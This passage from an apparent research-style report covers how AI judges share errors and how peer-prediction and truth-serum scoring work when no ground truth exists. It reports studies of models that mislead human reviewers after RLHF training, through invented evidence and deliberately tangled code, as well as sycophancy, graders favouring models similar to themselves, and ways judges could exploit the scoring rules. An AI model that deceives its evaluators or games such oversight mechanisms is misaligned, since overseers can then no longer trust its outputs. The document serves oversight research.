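| Both right | 81% | 66% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 16% |
| They disagree | 18% | 18% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1% | 20% |

The funder sees only that the two judges agree 82% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, or 9%. The full average is 9% plus the rate at which both are wrong, which the funder can't work out from the verdicts alone.

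Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the Dawid–Skene method on real language models. For each pair of models, they took the lower of the two estimated error rates as a ceiling on how often both would accept the same false claim. On claims about film reviews, the true rate was above that ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs, which means the method had counted some of their shared mistakes as correct answers.

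### The shared-error formula

With labels, the funder can measure how much error two judges share. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

rate at which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is what correlation adds. Both judges can't be wrong more often than the better judge is wrong alone, so the lower error rate is an upper limit. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the possibilities are wide apart:

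| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Better judge's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest these error rates allow) | 5% | none |

Over 1,700 findings, the better judge would make about 85 mistakes. Comparing its verdicts with the other judge's would miss about 8 of them if the two judges' errors were independent, about 42 if they had a correlation of 0.3, and all 85 in the worst case.

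For three or more judges, even correct figures for every pair are not enough. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 findings, and every pair is wrong together on 10. Both of these cases fit:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 70 | 60 |
| One wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |

In both cases, the funder sees 70 unanimous verdicts and 30 two-to-one splits. In the first, every unanimous verdict is right and the majority is wrong in every split. In the second, 10 of the unanimous verdicts are wrong and the majority is right in every split.

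Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and shows that it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so no voting scheme that picks one of the models' answers could have got those right. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure has a wide interval (3.0% to 8.1%) because there were so few problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

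### Errors grow more alike as models improve

Two large studies from 2025 found that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation.

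Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer somewhat more often, but higher accuracy was associated with a larger increase. In a regression on the first leaderboard's data, the estimated rate was 60% for an average pair from different companies, 62% for an average pair from the same company, and about 74% for a pair from different companies that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

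Shared training text is one possible reason that models make the same mistakes, but there are others. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and good models may prefer those. Mistakes in an answer key would also make good models appear to share errors, because they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes on questions asking for rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

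Shared mistakes distort the results when one AI grades another. If the funder in the earlier example used one judge's verdicts to grade the other, which is 75% accurate, it would measure an accuracy of 82%. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for being right where the grader was wrong.

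Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without an answer key, and found that graders favoured models similar to themselves even after adjusting for accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

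Models can also agree with one another more than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school students had gone wrong in 100 tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses human experts had settled on. A tester who compared the models only with each other would have thought their diagnoses reliable.

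### Nine judges, about two votes

The usual argument for a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is better than chance, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far this holds for nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The label for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people.

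Kohli converts correlation into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady. For k judges with average error correlation ρ̄, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would give 1.95. Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

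The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two further sets of questions the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but independent judges would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

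Ambiguity in the sentence pairs doesn't explain the result. Many pairs were ambiguous, and the annotators' majority answer is a debatable ground truth, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On a test of chatbot replies with fixed right answers, it was worth 1.99.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 AI judges, which differed in model and prompt, to validate product data for online shops. The panel had about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt.

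Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence than agreement between different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 runs on graduate-level science questions by GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. When at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### A lower bound from shared contradictions

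Consistency checks for a single judge can be extended to find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so exactly one is true, and ask two judges about each claim separately. If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often the two judges accept the same false claim.

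Suppose the two judges see 100 pairs of opposite claims about numbers, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. On 10 pairs, both judges accept the false claim. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so someone who knows no arithmetic can see that they share an error. On the other 4, both reject the true claim. The true rate of shared error is 10%, and the visible errors give a lower bound of 6%.

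Gorbett and colleagues call the 4 hidden errors shared flips, which contain no contradiction. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair would turn a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any verdict, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can tell the two apart. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the lower bound is the best possible without further assumptions. The best upper bound is the rate at which both judges accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

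The study tested 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The misconceptions dataset had no suitable opposites, so the lower bound covers only the other four. The study read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

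With the models' own answers, the lower bound caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, partly because many models tended to say yes to everything, which produces contradictions. After the researchers removed this tendency, the bound caught 30% to 78%. For a typical pair of models on the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the pairs on which both models accepted the same claim were shared errors, and the bound could prove only 2% to 11%.

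The bound catches the smallest fraction of shared errors when judges answer consistently. With one type of probe, trained on both claims of each pair, it caught only 5% of the shared errors on questions about a passage, and shared flips made up 73% of all the shared errors there. A developer who trains a judge to pass consistency checks could push the bound close to zero without reducing the shared error.

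The funder can apply the method to all 2,000 findings by asking each judge, in separate conversations, whether a repeat will succeed and whether it will not. If both judges say yes to both questions on 60 findings, they share at least 60 errors. If there are no such findings, the funder learns little about how many errors they share. As before, the method would produce false alarms if the questions were worded so that both claims could be true.

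### Choosing a panel

Choosing models from different developers does less to make their errors independent than one would expect. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim changed little, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its models came from different families. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers.

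By this formula, accuracy can matter more than variety. Two judges with error rates of 10% and an error correlation of 0.4 are both wrong on 1% + 3.6% = 4.6% of questions. Two judges with error rates of 20% and an error correlation of 0.1 are both wrong on 4% + 1.6% = 5.6%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern. On simple facts, both judges in the pair with the least correlated errors accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%.

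A varied panel is worth using once the candidate judges are about equally accurate. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated use of one model of matched quality, although combining models rarely beat the best single one. A weak judge can make a panel worse. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the majority verdict more accurate.

The funder should therefore use its labelled findings to identify the most accurate judge, and then a second that is nearly as accurate but wrong on different findings. The first judge was right on 204 of its 240 confident verdicts. Suppose the second is right on 192 of the same findings, and both are wrong on 20. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7, so their errors overlap much more than chance would explain.

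| Second judge | Verdicts | First judge right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 196 | 176 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Disagrees | 44 | 28 | 64% | 49% to 76% |

When the two judges agree, the estimated chance that a confident verdict is right rises from 85% to 90%. If the funder had assumed that the judges' errors were independent, it would have estimated about 96%. Disagreement is more informative, and the funder could send the findings the judges disagree on to a specialist. These percentages apply to the untested findings only if the judges share errors about as often there as on the tested ones, which is doubtful if both have read the same commentary on famous studies that failed to replicate.

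Without labels, nobody can identify the best judge, but a small panel keeps the funder from relying entirely on the worst one. Three to five judges are enough, since more add almost nothing. The funder should count a unanimous verdict as about two independent opinions, or fewer if all the judges learned from the same mistaken papers.

If the specialist also has time to check some of the agreed verdicts, the funder should start with those where the less confident judge's confidence is lowest. When Gorbett and colleagues used the probes to rank agreed claims this way, 23% of the tenth ranked first for checking were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. Ranking by confidence taken from the models' own answers worked less well.

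## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction scores each answer by how much it helps to predict other respondents' answers. Unlike counting agreements, which takes the judges' answers as given, it is meant to influence the answers by giving honest, informative ones the highest scores, even if no one ever learns the right answer. Economists designed such scores to set payments to people. AI developers can use them as rewards in training, and testers can use them to rank AI systems.

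Paying people for agreeing with each other gives them an incentive to report what they expect others to say, even if their own experience was different. Suppose an eBay seller has excellent ratings and one buyer receives a broken lamp. That buyer still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so praise is the report most likely to match. The funder would have the same problem if it paid specialists for agreeing. A specialist who had privately seen a famous finding fail would earn more by saying that it will hold up.

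### Paying for information instead of agreement

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a way around this. A central office turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will report, and pays the first rater according to how accurate that forecast is. In their example, half of all products are high quality. Those products please 85% of buyers, and the rest please 45%. One rater has had a bad experience:

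1. The bad experience makes high quality less likely, so the chance that another rater is pleased falls from 65% to 54%.
2. If the rater reports honestly, the office forecasts 54%. The expected score, using the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, is 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.
3. If the rater falsely reports a good experience, the office forecasts 71%. The real chance is still 54%, so the expected score is 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

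Honesty pays more, even though praise is still more likely to match. The office can also raise every payment by the same factor, which keeps honesty the best choice and makes careful work more worthwhile.

The argument assumes that the other raters are honest and that the office knows the percentages. If all the raters agree to report a good experience whatever happens, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 every time, while honest raters average about −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggested guarding against collusion by having raters fund one another's payments, so that they can't all gain at once, and by choosing who is compared with whom only after the reports are in. An office that sees a suspicious pattern could also ask an outside expert to evaluate the product.

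### Answers that are more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, still assumes that respondents share prior beliefs, but nobody has to tell the office what those beliefs are. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns

ln(share who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

so it pays to give an answer that is more common than the group expected. A separate payment for accurate predictions keeps the predictions honest.

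A puzzle from the slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) shows why this can favour the truth. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it is back where it started? The correct answer is four, although three seems obvious, and the people who set the question for a 1982 American college entrance exam got it wrong. Anyone who works out the correct answer can guess that most people will say three, but people who say three seldom think of four.

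Suppose the right answer to a question is four. Of 100 people, 20 answer four and correctly predict the 20–80 split, while the other 80 answer three and expect only 2% to say four. The geometric mean of the predictions for four is 3.17%, so four scores ln(20/3.17) = 1.84. Three scores −0.16 because it is less common than people predicted, so the right answer scores higher even though most people got it wrong.

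The same arithmetic would reward a false belief if a close-knit 20% held it and outsiders had barely heard of it. The serum gives people a reason to say what they believe, but those beliefs can still be wrong. The evidence with people is also mainly about honesty. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

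*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the idea to a single language model. The method divides the probability the model gives an answer after the question by the probability it gives the same answer after a question mark alone, then picks the answer with the highest ratio. On 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, both now very old, by up to 24 percentage points, though it did not help on every type of question. Because there are no other respondents' answers to compare, the method mainly corrects for phrases that are common whatever the question.

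### Forecasting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is simpler. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two separate teams, and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and answer well, their best strategy is to look for the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for forecasts of human extinction. They also propose rewarding people for predicting how others judge the quality of an explanation or the value of a measure to reduce risk.

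Karger and colleagues tested this method on ten questions about quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, whose answers became known within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for being close to the real outcomes, another could win them for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where lower is better and the lottery group's mean is zero.

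| Basis for the prizes | Error of the central estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Forecasters scored reciprocally were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes in their central estimates and slightly less accurate over the whole range, and they beat the lottery group on both. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The experiment shows that people forecast well when they have to predict an accurate panel, but it didn't test whether two panels would stay accurate if each had only the other to predict.

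In a second study, with two teams of a dozen strong forecasters, each team predicted only the other team's estimates of how various American policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths. Their estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues think the teams' recommendations look sound in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

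Karger and colleagues give an example of how the method can go wrong. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, 500 million is the only equilibrium left, provided they expect serious modelling to lead everyone to the same number.

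Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues' solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With five AI judges, the chance is 59%, so a judge that found the article would usually score better by ignoring it.

### Markets that settle on their last forecast

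A prediction market normally pays out when the event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that needs no event:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and each give a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that is 10%, it collects ten forecasts on average.
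3. The last few participants receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns more the further they moved the previous forecast towards the final one.

Suppose the market's forecast for finding 17 is 50%, a participant moves it to 70%, and the final forecast is 80%. The participant earns 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17. If the final forecast is 40%, the participant loses 0.17.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and so knows the most, which makes the final forecast a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Without a gap between the scored participants and the final one, a participant might try to mislead the forecaster whose forecast determines their payment. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything because nobody has improved on it.

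Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium when participants are rational, share the same prior beliefs, and have pieces of information that are independent once the truth is fixed. Standard prediction markets need much the same assumptions, but AI judges that share errors violate the independence assumption. Participants may also care about something besides the payment. If whoever wrote finding 17 pushes up its price, there will be no later outcome that makes them lose the bet or rewards those who bet the other way.

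There is little evidence of how well such methods work in practice. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that markets of this kind could be as accurate as traditional ones and also handle long-range questions. Srinivasan and colleagues report that methods that work without outcomes have had limited testing, with mixed results that depend on details of the design.

### Source, target and expert

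Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) built a version for language models. It uses three roles. The source is the system whose answer earns a score, the target is another system that answered the same question, and the expert is a model that predicts the target's answer. For one question, it works like this:

1. The source and the target each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. The expert reads a few earlier questions with the answers that both systems gave, to learn how those answers go together.
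3. In one conversation, the expert predicts the target's answer without help from the source. Suppose it gives the target's actual answer a probability of 0.25.
4. In another conversation, it also sees the source's answer to the new question, and the probability rises to 0.5.
5. The source earns ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = ln 2, or about 0.69.

If the source's answer had lowered the probability to 0.125, the source would have lost 0.69. Each system serves as the source for every other system, and the scores are added together. The expert can estimate how one answer changes the probability of another without knowing whether either is right.

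Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. A participant is honest if it reports the answer it believes, even if that answer is wrong. The proof assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is.

Because this assumption is unrealistic, they also prove a weaker result for systems whose beliefs differ but come from one population. With enough participants and experts, nobody can gain much by lying. Suppose one system's answer can change the probability of another's by a factor of at most 2.7, and prior beliefs can differ by the same factor. For yes-or-no questions, about 1,300 participants and as many experts are then enough, by their formula, to limit the average gain from lying to 0.1, with 95% probability. Fewer may well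 be enough, since the formula doesn't give the smallest number that would work. Their main training experiment had four participants and one expert.

### What happened with real models

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Training on an ordinary AI judge's ratings of each answer from 1 to 10 recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

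Another experiment compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the AI judge, the judge did worse than chance at telling the two apart. Peer prediction got better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert.

Their explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies heavily on the source's answer. An honest answer greatly improves its predictions, and a deceptive one greatly hurts them. A strong expert can already guess what the target will say, so the source's answer has little effect on its predictions.

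Results for individual questions were weaker. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, where chance is 50%. The lowest figure came from an expert that was smaller than the participants, so a gap in size doesn't guarantee success. Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores correlated with correctness for answers from participants with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The correlations, shown in the table, are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong.

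| Size of the expert or AI judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers got higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. A funder should therefore ask a trustworthy AI directly if it has one about as capable as the systems the funder is testing. Peer prediction is more promising when those systems are far more capable than anything the funder trusts.

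Across categories of questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The correlation for the funder's findings from psychology and economics could be anywhere in that range.

The deception in most of these experiments was artificial. Qiu and colleagues told models to give false but convincing answers, and used another prompt to remove any admission that the answers were false. They saw the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human approval. But that model was small and is now old, and it had learned to fool human graders, not to get a high peer-prediction score. A capable system that knew the scoring rule and tried to exploit it would be a much harder test.

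### High scores without the truth

A simple case shows what the guarantee leaves out. Suppose half of the funder's findings are sound and, independently, half are famous. Each judge is right about soundness 80% of the time, independently of the others, and always recognises a famous finding. The expert knows how the judges' answers are correlated but can't assess a finding itself, so without help it gives every answer a probability of 50%.

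| How the judges answer | Average score per comparison |
|---|---|
| All give their honest opinion | 0.07 |
| One says the opposite of what it believes, and the expert expects honesty | −0.21 for that judge |
| All say "yes" every time | 0 |
| All say the opposite of what they believe | 0.07 |
| All say "yes" to famous findings and "no" to the rest | 0.69 |

Two honest judges agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of findings, so an honest judge's average score is 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) = 0.07. A judge scores lower if it lies while the others are honest. If all the judges always say "yes", an expert that knows this can predict their answers without help, so they score zero. This improves on the method of Miller and colleagues, in which constant praise scored highest.

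If all participants swap "yes" and "no", they score exactly as well as if they were all honest. The average score measures how much information one answer carries about another, and relabelling the answers doesn't change that. The theorem allows this because it rules out only equilibria that score higher than honesty. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* notes that a single participant whom everyone knows to be honest can be enough to make the others expect honesty. With AI judges, finding such a participant is the original problem. If an expert has learned from earlier examples that one judge always says the opposite, it could even give that judge a full score.

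Judges that answer according to how famous a finding is score about ten times as high as honest ones. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only lies that a participant could construct from its own answer, such as swapping "yes" and "no". A real judge also sees the finding and can base its answer on anything in it. If the expert could recognise famous findings, it would predict these judges' answers unaided and their score would fall to zero. So the small expert that did best in the experiments is also the easiest to exploit in this way.

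The judges would give these answers sincerely, without conspiring, if they had all learned from textbooks that present famous findings as established. A judge that ignored the textbooks and assessed whether the findings were sound would score nothing, since its answers wouldn't help anyone predict the others. It could score higher by also reporting the textbook view in a long answer, such as the whole chains of reasoning that Qiu and colleagues scored, but it couldn't do so in a bare "yes" or "no".

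A related difficulty arises when only one judge has a piece of evidence. If only one judge notices a coding error in finding 17, reporting it doesn't help predict the other judges' answers, even though the funder would want to know about it. Qiu and colleagues recommend large, diverse groups, in which no system can be sure that it alone knows something. In their slides, they describe this remedy and their similar one for collusion as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

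They also tried groups of four with different numbers of deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but deception scored better when two or three of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honesty still mostly scored better, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Settling a few questions with real outcomes

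A funder that can obtain some labels could use them to encourage honest answers. It collects all the verdicts, picks a few findings at random, has them repeated, and rewards each respondent for being right on those. Respondents don't know which findings it will pick, so they have a reason to be careful about all of them.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studied this idea for tasks such as students grading one another's work, where a teaching assistant can check a few of the grades. Paying respondents for agreeing with the assistant on the checked work, and a flat amount for the rest, gave stronger incentives and needed fewer checks than a large set of methods that combine checks with peer prediction. Under the simpler scheme, a respondent's pay doesn't depend on what other respondents say,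 so a group has nothing to gain by agreeing on a false answer.

Suppose the funder hires specialists to assess the 1,700 untested findings and can afford to repeat 80 of them. If a careful assessment takes $20 worth of a specialist's effort and raises the chance of being right from 50% to 80%, the bonus for each correct verdict on a repeated finding must be at least $20 / (80/1,700 × 0.3), or about $1,420, to make the effort worthwhile. Fewer repeats would require a larger bonus.

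Checks also expose a joint swap quickly. If a judge's beliefs are right 80% of the time but it reports the opposite, its reports would be right on about two of ten randomly chosen findings, and on six or more less than 1% of the time. A shared misconception about one kind of finding takes more labels to detect, because the funder needs enough labeled findings of that kind.

Gao and colleagues' result is theoretical and concerns people who respond to payment. Qiu and colleagues didn't test the remedy on AI models, because they gave the models no labels during peer-prediction training. They recommend using a small labelled set to choose the expert, which the funder could do with its 300 labels. Based on the computing time they report, scoring all 2,000 findings would take only a few hours on one processor. The funder should then check whether the scores identify wrong verdicts better than plain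 disagreement between two judges does.

Random checks work for the funder because it can replicate any finding on its list. Someone who wants forecasts for 2050 can check only questions that resolve sooner, and respondents can tell from the dates which questions those are. The reward then gives them a direct reason to be careful about the short-range questions but not about 2050.

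## Using human judgment where people know only part of the answer

Few specialists can say whether a repeat of finding 17 would succeed, but many people know something relevant. A statistician can check whether the reported averages are possible for a sample of that size. A psychologist from another field may notice that a questionnaire doesn't measure what its title indicates. A member of staff with no scientific training can open a paper that the judge cites and check for the quoted sentence. Each of them judges one aspect of the verdict, or rules something out, and leaves the rest open. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable.

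People can also say what they value. Whether it is worse to fund a false finding or to ignore a sound one depends on the funder's aims, and no replication would settle it. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people will keep this role however capable AI becomes, because an action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, can't be in line with human values. A critic replied that people's answers change with the framing of a question, and that a capable AI could predict a committee's decision without convening it. Bridgers and colleagues answered that people would still have to check the predictions. Framing matters to the funder either way, because its board might accept a plan described as building 85 of 100 programmes on sound findings but reject the same plan described as building 15 on false ones. Staff should therefore put the question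 both ways.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose reviewers rate the soundness of the judge's reports from 0 to 100. Each rating is off by a random amount, typically 20 points, and every reviewer also gives 8 points too many to reports that read well. With 100 independent reviewers, the random error in the average shrinks to 20/√100 = 2 points, but reports that read well still get 8 points too many. Adding reviewers can't remove a systematic error, just as running one judge more times can't.

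Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such a shift among people who rate AI answers for a living, but they have no data on whether it happens. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by UK AISI, notes that a procedure can avoid systematic error only by asking different questions. For instance, if reviewers overrate fluent reports, the funder could show them the judge's claims as a bare list.

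The post also explains why a low error rate is not enough. Reviewers might be wrong on only 2% of the questions they usually see, but an AI that has learned what persuades them could steer them towards that 2%. One reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate without the right answers. A reply suggested comparing ordinary reviewers with larger, more expert teams that take more time. This comparison helps only where extra effort brings people closer to the truth.

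### What a model learns from human approval

Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences.
3. The developer trains the AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the people share a bias, the reward model copies it, and optimising against the reward model amplifies it. Suppose 70% of a system's draft answers are right, 20% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but so convincing that the reward model scores them above the right ones. A single draft is wrong 30% of the time. If the system writes eight drafts and shows the highest-scoring one, the answer is wrong whenever at least one draft is convincingly wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of the time.

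Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also grades the answer, since the same misconception may affect both.

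The best-known experiment with human reviewers used models that are now very old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to score well on substitutes for human approval. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

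| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But the model had learned to invent convincing evidence, argue consistently for wrong answers, and write tangled programs that passed the few tests reviewers tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests the reward was the problem. Reviewers with more time might have done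 better.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the trial results and began withdrawing it three days later.

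Human reviewers can also miss mistakes that no human would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that tests another model for hidden aims and names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer who checks for the usual human mistakes might never look at the file name.

### Testing a human procedure against answers held back from it

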